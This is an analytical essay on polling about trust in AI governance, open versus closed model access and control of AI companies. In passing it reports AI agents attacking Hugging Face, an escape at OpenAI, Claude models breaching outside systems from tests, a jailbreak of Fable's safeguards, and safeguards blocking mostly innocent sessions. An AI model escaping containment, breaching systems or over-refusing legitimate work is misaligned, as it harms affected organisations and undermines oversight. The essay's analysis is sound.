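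An 81% result could mean that Singapore regulates AI well, or that Singaporeans trust their government with most things. People in some countries may also be more reluctant to criticise their rulers to a pollster. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people how far they trust their government in general, or on something like food safety. If Singapore also scored 81% on food safety, the AI result would be weak evidence of what people think about AI regulation in particular.

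Trust in an AI product can differ from trust in government to regulate AI. In Brazil, 48% of people trust their government to regulate AI, as do 46% in Sweden, but Laughlin gives ChatGPT a net trust score of 55.5 in Brazil and only 10.5 in Sweden. He says distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. His figures don't quite support this, since Sweden and the Netherlands both score below the United States, which scores 18.

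*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study that describes a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful about its future. Within the United States, however, people who use AI at work every day worry less about their jobs, so some other feature of rich countries is a more likely cause of the fear than AI use itself. One possible cause is that rich countries have more office jobs that AI can do. In the United States, Anthropic found that people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job loss than those with a high school education or less.

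### What a trust question can measure

YouGov and Morning Consult mostly question people from opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. Pew, Gallup and the ABC poll use probability-based panels, which recruit members at random and so can include people who would never volunteer for a survey. Weighting can correct an opt-in panel for age or education, but not easily for how much its members like computers, which matters in surveys about AI.

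A larger sample doesn't make a survey more representative. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to its presidential poll and still predicted the wrong winner. The Anthropic Public Record's margin of error of 0.6 points accounts only for chance. The survey represents people who are online, and since those who avoid AI are more worried about their jobs, it probably slightly understates that worry. The problem is likely to be worse in poorer countries. Stanford HAI warns that in another large online survey, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated.

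The low trust in companies and government probably isn't due to the choice of panel, since it also appears in the probability-based surveys by Pew and Gallup. A bigger problem is that many respondents know little about what they are judging. When Pew Research Center asked in February which type of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents, the kind of system that attacked Hugging Face five months later. About half had heard only a little about AI. According to Laughlin's figures, 73% of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April, and 44% had no opinion of OpenAI. People may also be unaware of these gaps, since Rutgers found a difference between how much people know about AI and how much they think they know.

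People who have never heard of Anthropic can still have sensible views about AI companies. They may know that these companies compete fiercely and profit from moving fast, and that they themselves have no way to check what the companies tell them. That knowledge justifies caution, but it isn't enough to tell a careful company from a careless one, which people don't have to do when they answer a general question about "AI companies".

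Low trust is a problem for the public only if it is misplaced. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people should want well-placed trust rather than simply more trust. The rise in trust that Gallup measured in 2025 was bad for the public if businesses were using AI irresponsibly that year. Pollsters and businesses often treat low trust as a problem to fix. Laughlin calls it a growing threat to the AI industry, and companies do lose customers over it.

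Whether a person is right to trust a company may also depend on that person's circumstances. Americans earning over $100,000 a year give AI companies a net score of +11, while those earning under $50,000 give them −22. Both groups could be right about their own prospects if the same companies mostly make life easier for people with high incomes and mostly threaten the jobs of everyone else. It is also possible that the poorer group is misinformed or the richer one is complacent.

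## Whom the public would put in charge

Someone who distrusts both AI companies and the government may still prefer one of them for a particular job. Pollsters have asked Americans who should run, regulate and own powerful AI, and who may set limits on its use. No institution comes first every time. People can reasonably choose different institutions for different jobs, but some of the differences come from how the questions were worded and which choices were offered.

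### Running it

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults. RAND, an American research institute, asked them in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership or "no oversight necessary".

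Respondents could also answer "none of the above", and more people chose that than any one of the six options. The two kinds of partnership were the most popular of the six and together got more than half of the answers that named an option. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues read "none of the above" as having no opinion, but someone who has thought hard and trusts nobody on the list would give the same answer. The list also left out nonprofit organisations, which an earlier question had mentioned as possible overseers. The partnerships may have done well partly because they are vague, like the "independent experts" in Anthropic's survey.

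On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% of the same respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each attitude related to people's choices, holding the others constant. With each extra point of concern about China, the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were about 14% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 11% higher. This implies that, compared with a rating of 0, a rating of 10 goes with nearly four times the odds of choosing the government and nearly three times the odds of choosing firms.

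Concern about China had no clear relationship with choosing either kind of partnership. It therefore seems to draw people towards American institutions, public or private, without deterring many from international ones. People who thought it more important to monitor advanced AI were more likely to choose a multinational partnership and less likely to choose private firms.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people who were more familiar with AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it, and infers that the worry is more about China than about AI. If so, a crisis over Taiwan could change whom Americans want to run AI, even if AI itself had not changed.

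### Regulating it

From December 12 to 15, 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). About one in ten wanted no regulation.

Voters chose some part of government more than twice as often as they chose the industry. The list split government into the states, Congress and the president, which together got 61%, but had only one option for industry. The margin of error was three points, so the top three options were practically level, and their order doesn't show that voters want the industry to regulate itself. Self-regulation also fits badly with the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, in which most people worried that AI companies were doing too little about safety, though that poll doesn't favour any particular regulator.

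Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided the problem of lopsided lists by running a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 adults in seven countries each compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 to 7.

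A proposal's purpose mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The gap between government and firms was only about three points, and the gap between international and national rules was about the same.

These averages understate people's preferences, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, and each of the other features also matched that often. The averages imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time when the proposals differed in purpose, and government about 53% of the time when they differed in who wrote the rules. People strongly prefer safety but only slightly prefer that government write the rules, and the preference for government doesn't hold everywhere.

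| Country | Preferred author of the rules | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Government | National |
| Germany | Government | International |
| India | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Government | International |
| United States | Government | No clear preference |

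People in all seven countries preferred safety to innovation, although in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They preferred government to firms for rules on policing and warfare, but had no clear preference between them for rules on the workplace. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that this is because firms are the main users of AI at work.

They argue that American policy, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, is out of step with public opinion, including opinion in the United States. The evidence for this is good on safety but much weaker on who should write the rules. Even the less popular kinds of proposal got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so a government that chose one of these might not face much resistance. The experiment also gave only two options for who would write the rules, so participants could not choose an independent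 body of experts, the most trusted option in several other surveys.

### Owning it

For its self-sponsored *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. Half the respondents, chosen at random, read that "a Senator" wanted to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The other half read the same thing with Sanders's name. Support was 69% without the name and 64% with it.

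With about 840 people in each half, chance alone could produce a gap of five points. The effect looks larger among Republicans, whose support was 59% without his name and 48% with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). A drop is expected when a plan carries a well-known socialist's name, but nearly half of Republicans still backed it.

The wording common to both versions may have mattered more than the name. There was no "not sure" option, so people without a view had to pick a side. "A fund owned by the American public" sounds friendlier than a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, which is how Newsday (2026) describes the bill. The question did not mention that the government would get voting shares, a detail explained in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Fortune, 2026). Nor did respondents read any of the objections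 listed in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), such as the companies' property rights and the risk of discouraging investment.

Earlier that month, Verasight gave people a list of AI policies and asked them to tick every one they would ask their state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular, a tax that pays for a dividend, got 39.9% (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). Many people who say yes to a proposal when asked about it might not have asked for it themselves. But the gap between 39.9% and the 69% support for Sanders's fund doesn't measure how soft that support is, because the policies are different and checklists usually produce lower figures.

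A September 2026 poll of Democratic voters went further and asked about public ownership *and operation* of whole industries, so a public body would run AI as well as own it. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned the poll from the Center for Strategic Politics and reported the results in Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). Large majorities supported public ownership and operation of health care and the electrical grid, and a slight majority supported it for railways. For AI, he reports only that far more voters were in favour than against, so supporters may not have been a majority.

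Phillips wants Democratic candidates to campaign on nationalisation, so he has a reason to present the results favourably. In *Popularist Public Ownership* (People's Policy Project, 2026), which carries the same article, he writes that a leading government role in AI "appears overwhelmingly popular". His advice is mainly about winning a Democratic primary, and a poll of Democratic voters is reasonable evidence for that, but it can't show how the rest of the country would react to the government running AI.

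### Setting limits on its use

In February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic over the company's limits on military use of its AI. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, commissioned Morning Consult to survey 1,976 US adults on February 25. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 67% thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how their products were used, even if the government wanted to use them differently.

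Support for the companies was 14 points lower when the pollsters asked more directly about a right to overrule the government, rather than a responsibility to set limits. On this question, 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, and 29% said they should have to give the military full access.

The direct question gave domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples of what a company might ban. Both were already unpopular with respondents. In the same survey, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, and only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons. Some of the 53% were therefore probably objecting to these uses of AI rather than supporting companies' right to decide. They might have answered differently if the example had been a company refusing to help find a kidnapped child.

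Four months later, Verasight found nearly the reverse. In disputes over AI safety, 49% said the government should generally have the final say, 15% said AI companies should, and 35% were unsure. Democrats in particular seem to have changed their minds. In February, 58% of them supported companies' right to restrict the use of their technology, and in June, 53% said the government should have the final say.

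People may side with whoever is trying to prevent something dangerous, which would explain both results. In February that was a company refusing the military. In a dispute over the safety of a new model, most people would expect it to be a government restraining a company. No survey has tested this explanation directly, but pollsters could by asking about a government that wants to release a model its maker considers unsafe.

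In June 2026 Fox News also asked 1,002 registered voters whether "Big Tech" or "big government" was the greater threat to the country's future. According to *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% said Big Tech and 47% said big government. In 2019, 58% chose the government and 35% chose tech companies. Big Tech's lead in 2026 could be due to chance, but the change since 2019 is too large for that. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain it.

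In an older survey by GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI policy, Americans trusted tech companies more than the government to manage AI, which suggests the same shift away from tech companies. But voters who see Big Tech as the greater threat may still not want the government to take over, because they could think it would run AI badly.

### Distrust of government and demand for regulation

Most Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities across age groups and education levels also doubt that government policy will ensure people use AI appropriately. Yet in Verasight's June survey, 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*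 reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think AI regulation is urgent, but few agree on whom to trust with it.

Differences between respondents can't fully explain this. Verasight asked the same people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Only 30% chose the government, while 49% would give it the final say in safety disputes. So at least 19% would let the government decide without saying they trusted its judgement more than the company's.

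### Do people want checks on power?

People may want the government to restrain the companies without wanting it to run AI. That can be sensible even if they think both are bad at spotting danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company and a government agency each catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly hold back 10% of safe ones. If the company decides alone, 40% of dangerous models get released. If both must approve a model and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get released (0.4 × 0.4), but 19% of safe models are held back instead of 10%.

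The benefit would be smaller if the agency relied on the company's own tests, because both would miss the same dangers. That may be one reason independent testing is so popular. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted outside evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. When Morning Consult asked in February whom people trusted most on AI decisions, an independent scientific or ethics review board came first with 22%, ahead of the military and AI companies at 14% each.

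The party figures also support this explanation. Democrats have much less confidence than Republicans in the current government to regulate AI, but almost the same share of each party (53% and 52%) would give it the final say over companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who trusted their government were no more likely than others to agree that AI needs regulation. Both results would be surprising if people wanted regulation because they trusted the regulator.

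Gallup found in 2025 that majorities favoured government regulation, shared rules among companies, independent testing and international cooperation. Respondents may have favoured these measures because they want several bodies to watch each other, or because they agree with anything that sounds responsible. The popularity of partnerships in the RAND survey is ambiguous for the same reason.

Giving the government the "final say" is also more than a check, since it puts the government above the company. Some of the 49% may have chosen it because the only other definite answer was to let the companies decide. A better question would also let people choose an independent body, or a rule that the company and the government must agree.

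### Are opinions still unformed?

Many people have no settled view about who should be in charge. In Verasight's survey, 56% of respondents didn't know enough about the dispute between Anthropic and the government to say which they trusted more. In the ITIF survey, a quarter weren't sure whom to trust on AI decisions, and 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A September poll of 1,502 registered voters found that they wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI, but AI came last among 13 issues they cared about. Gold (2026) notes in *The public wants a say in AI development* that the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed.

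Verasight offered "I'm not sure" as an answer to the question about the final say but not to the one about blocking a release. Excluding people who chose it raises the share who sided with the government on the first question from 49% to about 77%, close to the 81% who supported a power to block. The original gap may therefore be due more to the answer options than to how much power people want the government to have.

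But when Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents a short factual quiz about AI, those who knew more were more likely to support regulating it, so unformed opinions don't explain why people want regulation. People seem surer that someone should regulate AI than about who should do it, and a scandal or a successful regulator could still change many minds about who that should be.

### Do people just agree with what pollsters propose?

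Survey researchers have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes, a habit called acquiescence. It can easily affect AI polls, which ask about proposals that sound sensible and take no effort to support, such as requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests. *AI Governance*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, similarly complains that ordinary polls tend to find easy agreement.

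Pollsters can reduce the problem by putting both sides in the question. Rutgers found in August 2026 that 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *AI Topline* (2026) shows that 65% said too little and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, whose party held the presidency, 53% said too little.

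Survey respondents did not simply agree with every proposal. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, but only 16% wanted to override state AI laws. In the ITIF survey, 45% opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply with the government, and 35% supported it.

Support weakens when pollsters spell out a trade-off. Fathom found in spring 2026 that support for international coordination on artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking) dropped sharply once the question made clear that the United States would give up some control. The public was split on child safety, one of its top priorities, between checking AI products before launch and letting companies launch faster with monitoring afterwards.

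People's tendency to agree with survey statements probably helps explain why support for some safety rules reaches 89%. It doesn't explain the majorities that remain when pollsters also offer the opposite answer, but those questions mostly leave out the drawbacks of regulation. Someone who wants strict rules in general may still object when a rule delays a product they want or gives another country a say over American AI.

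## Giving everyone the strongest models, or only some people

Someone who distrusts both companies and the government might want to give everyone powerful AI. How much control that gives people depends on the kind of access, because some kinds are much easier to take away than others.

### The ladder of access

A developer with a new model has roughly four choices, and each one lets more people use the model than the one before.

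| Step | Example from 2026 | Who can still refuse or withdraw use |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it inside the company | The unreleased model in OpenAI's July test | The company, for everyone outside it |
| Offer it to vetted users | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | The company, by turning down an applicant or ending access, and the government, by ordering it to |
| Offer it to all, with safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | The company, by blocking a request, closing an account or withdrawing the model, and the government, by order |
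| Let anyone download the weights | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nobody, once a person has a copy and the hardware to run it |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an older, weaker model answers when someone asks the public version about certain risky subjects. Vetted users get a version without some of these safeguards.

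Three days after the launch, the US government showed that it could cut off access to both versions. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to deny them to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreigners from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor security holes that other public models could also find. Customers who had done nothing wrong went without access for more than two weeks. Anthropic added a safeguard, and the Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 but reserved the right to bring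 it back.

No such order could switch off a downloaded model, though its licence may still set conditions. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, need a separate agreement with the company. That gives Moonshot grounds to sue a business, but it won't stop a criminal from running a copy.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most people. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most individuals therefore have to use it through a hosting company. A host can refuse them, but they can try another. Smaller open-weight models run on a single chip, but the best of them scored 23 points below the top model on a common index.

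### The case for wide access

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wrote that its benefits should be shared with the world as broadly as possible, and that a free society should aim to empower people as much as it can. He added that Meta would have to be careful about which models it made open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might release fewer open-source models.

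Meta then moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. In August 2026, Zuckerberg published a longer letter in which he called wide distribution a safeguard against concentrated power, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He also promised that Meta would soon resume releasing some open models.

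Zuckerberg's main promise is a personal agent for billions of people, free or at low cost, according to The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test*. If that agent runs on Meta's computers, it belongs on the third step of the ladder, because Meta can change it or switch it off. Billions of people would gain a useful tool but little power over Meta, and open weights would give them more.

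Some security researchers want open weights for this reason. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini worry that a government may restrict a closed model, or that its developer may quietly stop it from helping with security work. Neither can happen to a copy that researchers run on their own machines. But open weights offer less protection against someone with far more AI, such as a large company. Some 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and few people could afford to run that many.

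Wide access also treats adults as people who can run their own lives. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards come on in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. Suppose, using invented figures, that they come on in 4% of sessions and that one session in 10,000 is a real attempt at misuse. The safeguards would then interrupt 400 sessions in every 10,000, and at least 399 of those would be innocent. Most of these users only get an answer from a weaker model, which is a small inconvenience for most people but a much larger one for someone who works in computer security.

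The economic argument for open models is that they make AI cheaper for everyone. Any company with the hardware can host one, so hosts compete on price. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimates that the cost of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell fiftyfold in three years, and credits open models with much of the drop. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its explanation is plausible. However, this benefit comes from models that are cheap and good enough, so it is a weak reason to publish the strongest one.

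Defenders need access too. When the leading commercial models refused to help Hugging Face during the break-in, it turned to GLM, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. A defender who has to ask permission during an attack may get it too late.

### How much danger does one more open model add?

Academic defenders of open models have mostly argued about how to measure the danger. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) say the right measure is marginal risk, the extra harm people could do with an open model compared with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. They found existing research too weak to estimate this risk for most kinds of misuse. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier*, published in computer scientist Andrew Ng's newsletter The Batch, more bluntly accuses a few leading laboratories of portraying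 open models as the danger and their own guarded models as the defence.

Marginal risk is the right test for a single release, but it can mislead when there are many. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit known security holes in the Chrome browser. Forkast reports that it scored 32%, compared with 24% for an earlier open-weight model. The leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than what an attacker could already download. Seven releases that each added eight points would take open models from 24% to 80%, past the leading US models' average, even though each increase might be small enough to pass the test by itself.

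### The case for holding back

A company can publish a model's weights later, but it can't take them back once they're published. When Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable, Anthropic could repair it for every user at once. Moonshot can't repair copies of its models on other people's machines. When it is unclear whether a model is safe to publish, the company has a good reason to start with access it can withdraw.

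The other argument is that one malicious user can do more damage than many good users can make up for. Thousands of people were using AI to fix spreadsheets at the time, but that didn't help Deere and the hacker's other victims. Bostrom and Amodei fear that a single attacker could kill huge numbers of people. The public evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology, where the trial with novices was inconclusive. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

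Anthropic gave similar reasons in April 2026 for not releasing Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic introduces 'Claude Mythos 5' and 'Claude Fable 5'* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities in testing. Anthropic said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try them on a less risky model. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought giving them extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

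Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after deciding that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can't easily tell whether its safeguards improved quickly, it had been too cautious in April, or competition hurried it.

### Who counts as trustworthy

Vetted access requires someone to choose who gets it. The first organisations with access to Mythos Preview included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 others, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. By June, around 200 organisations had access.

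It makes sense to start with companies like these because billions of people depend on their software, and one repair at Microsoft or Apple can protect a huge number of them. But they are some of the richest companies in the world, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. A small hospital or a local water company may need the help more, because it has no security team.

The main criticism is that a private firm is deciding who is trustworthy. A bank that is refused a licence can usually challenge the regulator in court, but an organisation that Anthropic leaves out has no obvious place to appeal. Anthropic does work with the US government on the programme, but that may not reassure organisations in other countries, such as a hospital in Brazil. This is a good objection to Anthropic choosing the users, but a much weaker objection to restricting access, because an independent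 body could vet users under published criteria.

Vetting an organisation also does not vet the people who work there. Two hundred organisations can employ millions of people between them, so how well vetting works depends heavily on how many of those employees can use the model and whether anyone checks what they do with it.

### Taking hacking out of the training

In October 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but first tried to make the model worse at hacking. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related material from two stages of training, including the practice tasks, and kept general coding. The idea is that teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than removing a refusal added at the end of training.

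K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the score of K3.1 Pro's predecessor as 33%.

Without the filtering, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, or about a sixth, and the published model still scored nearly two and a half times as high as the old one. But it failed about twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version (19% compared with 9.5%). If the additional failures were on the hardest tasks, the loss may matter more than the average scores suggest, but no one can tell unless Moonshot publishes the results for each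 task.

Hacking is probably hard to filter out, because finding a security hole largely means reading code closely and noticing what its author missed, which good programmers also do. A company that wants to sell a coding model can't remove that ability. Biology may be more promising, because dangerous work there depends more on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data of fairly small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after considerable further training, and their other abilities hardly suffered. However, they could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

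Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that frontier includes Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users. An open model slightly worse than Mythos 5 would meet Moonshot's standard and still give everyone nearly the same abilities that Anthropic thought too dangerous for the public.

Moonshot may have had other reasons to filter. The week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. Even so, Moonshot's comparison of the two versions is useful, and other developers of open models could publish the same kind of test.

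### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting the best closed models achieves less if open ones soon catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had first reached 337 points 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared.

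Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, even by accident, so the private ones are probably a better guide. The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate of nine months for Chinese models as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' answers.

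All these figures compare publicly available models. Laboratories may have had equally good models in private for some time before release, which would make the full gap between the first people to get access and the last longer.

A model can also be further behind in a dangerous skill than its general score suggests. In July, Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on several general rankings, but it scored less than half as well as they did at exploiting Chrome's security holes. About three months later, K3.1 Pro did far better than its predecessor on Moonshot's own test, even after the filtering. The two tests are different, so it is unclear how much the gap has narrowed, but it would be unwise to assume that it is still as wide.

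If the United States restricts only closed models, it will probably delay wide access to their abilities by three to ten months. The strongest open-weight model comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and Washington can't order it to keep the next one private. Washington could ban American companies from using Chinese models, as the White House hinted in late July. Nvidia's chief executive then published a letter opposing limits on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, @IT reports. Google and OpenAI also signed. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or software that open models make more useful. But whatever their motives, a ban would bind only companies that obey the law and wouldn't stop a hacker who has a copy of a model.

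A lead of a few months can still help if defenders use it. A software company can often repair a known security hole in weeks, so early access to Mythos probably did some lasting good. Other defences take much longer. Replacing the encryption in banks, phones and power stations normally takes years, so a lead of three to ten months would cover only the beginning of that work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to new encryption at the start of December, after recent advances in cryptography. He thinks some of AI's future abilities could have terrifying consequences if American closed models did not have a large lead.

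## Control by the companies that build AI

As long as the strongest models stay on their makers' computers, everyone else depends on how a few companies behave. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI. Whether the companies deserve more trust depends on whether they act safely when it costs them money, and on who can force them to.

### What would make a company trustworthy

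A company deserves trust with a dangerous product if it wants roughly what the public wants, has the skill to achieve it, lets outsiders check its work, and answers to somebody who can stop it. It needs all four. A well-meaning company that can't contain its models will still hurt people, and outside inspections do little good if the company doesn't have to fix the faults they find.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). This legal form lets directors give up profit for the public purpose but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, so most of the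 people the companies are supposed to benefit cannot enforce it.

The companies' recent record on competence is poor. Besides the escape at OpenAI, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But counting admitted incidents is a bad way to rank companies, because a company that tested less or kept quiet would have a cleaner record.

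Skilled staff may also see a problem but be unable to act on it. According to a New York Times report that Duball cites in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face, and executives had pushed for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI's main failing was that the people who saw the danger couldn't stop the work.

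### Who can stop Anthropic

Two groups share control of Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes their powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects and can remove most of the directors. The seven co-founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

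According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the founders' share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, and the majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei doesn't control it alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders.

Suppose Anthropic's managers planned to release a model next week that the trustees thought dangerous. The board could order a delay or dismiss Amodei, but the trust could do neither. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust could only replace the directors it elects and hope that the new ones acted. This would be slow, so the model might be released before the new directors could stop it.

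The trust can also be overruled. In May, before the October filing, Fried and Reiter (2026) described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of stockholders dismiss Anthropic's guardians. They use "guardians" to mean people who may put a company's mission ahead of its investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people whose work the trust should restrain can set it aside when enough of them agree. This is a serious weakness, although it would also protect the company from foolish trustees.

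The founders' special share begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. Dissolving the founders' holding company can also end the arrangement. The trust keeps its power over the board after that, though separate rules allow the company to amend it. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder.

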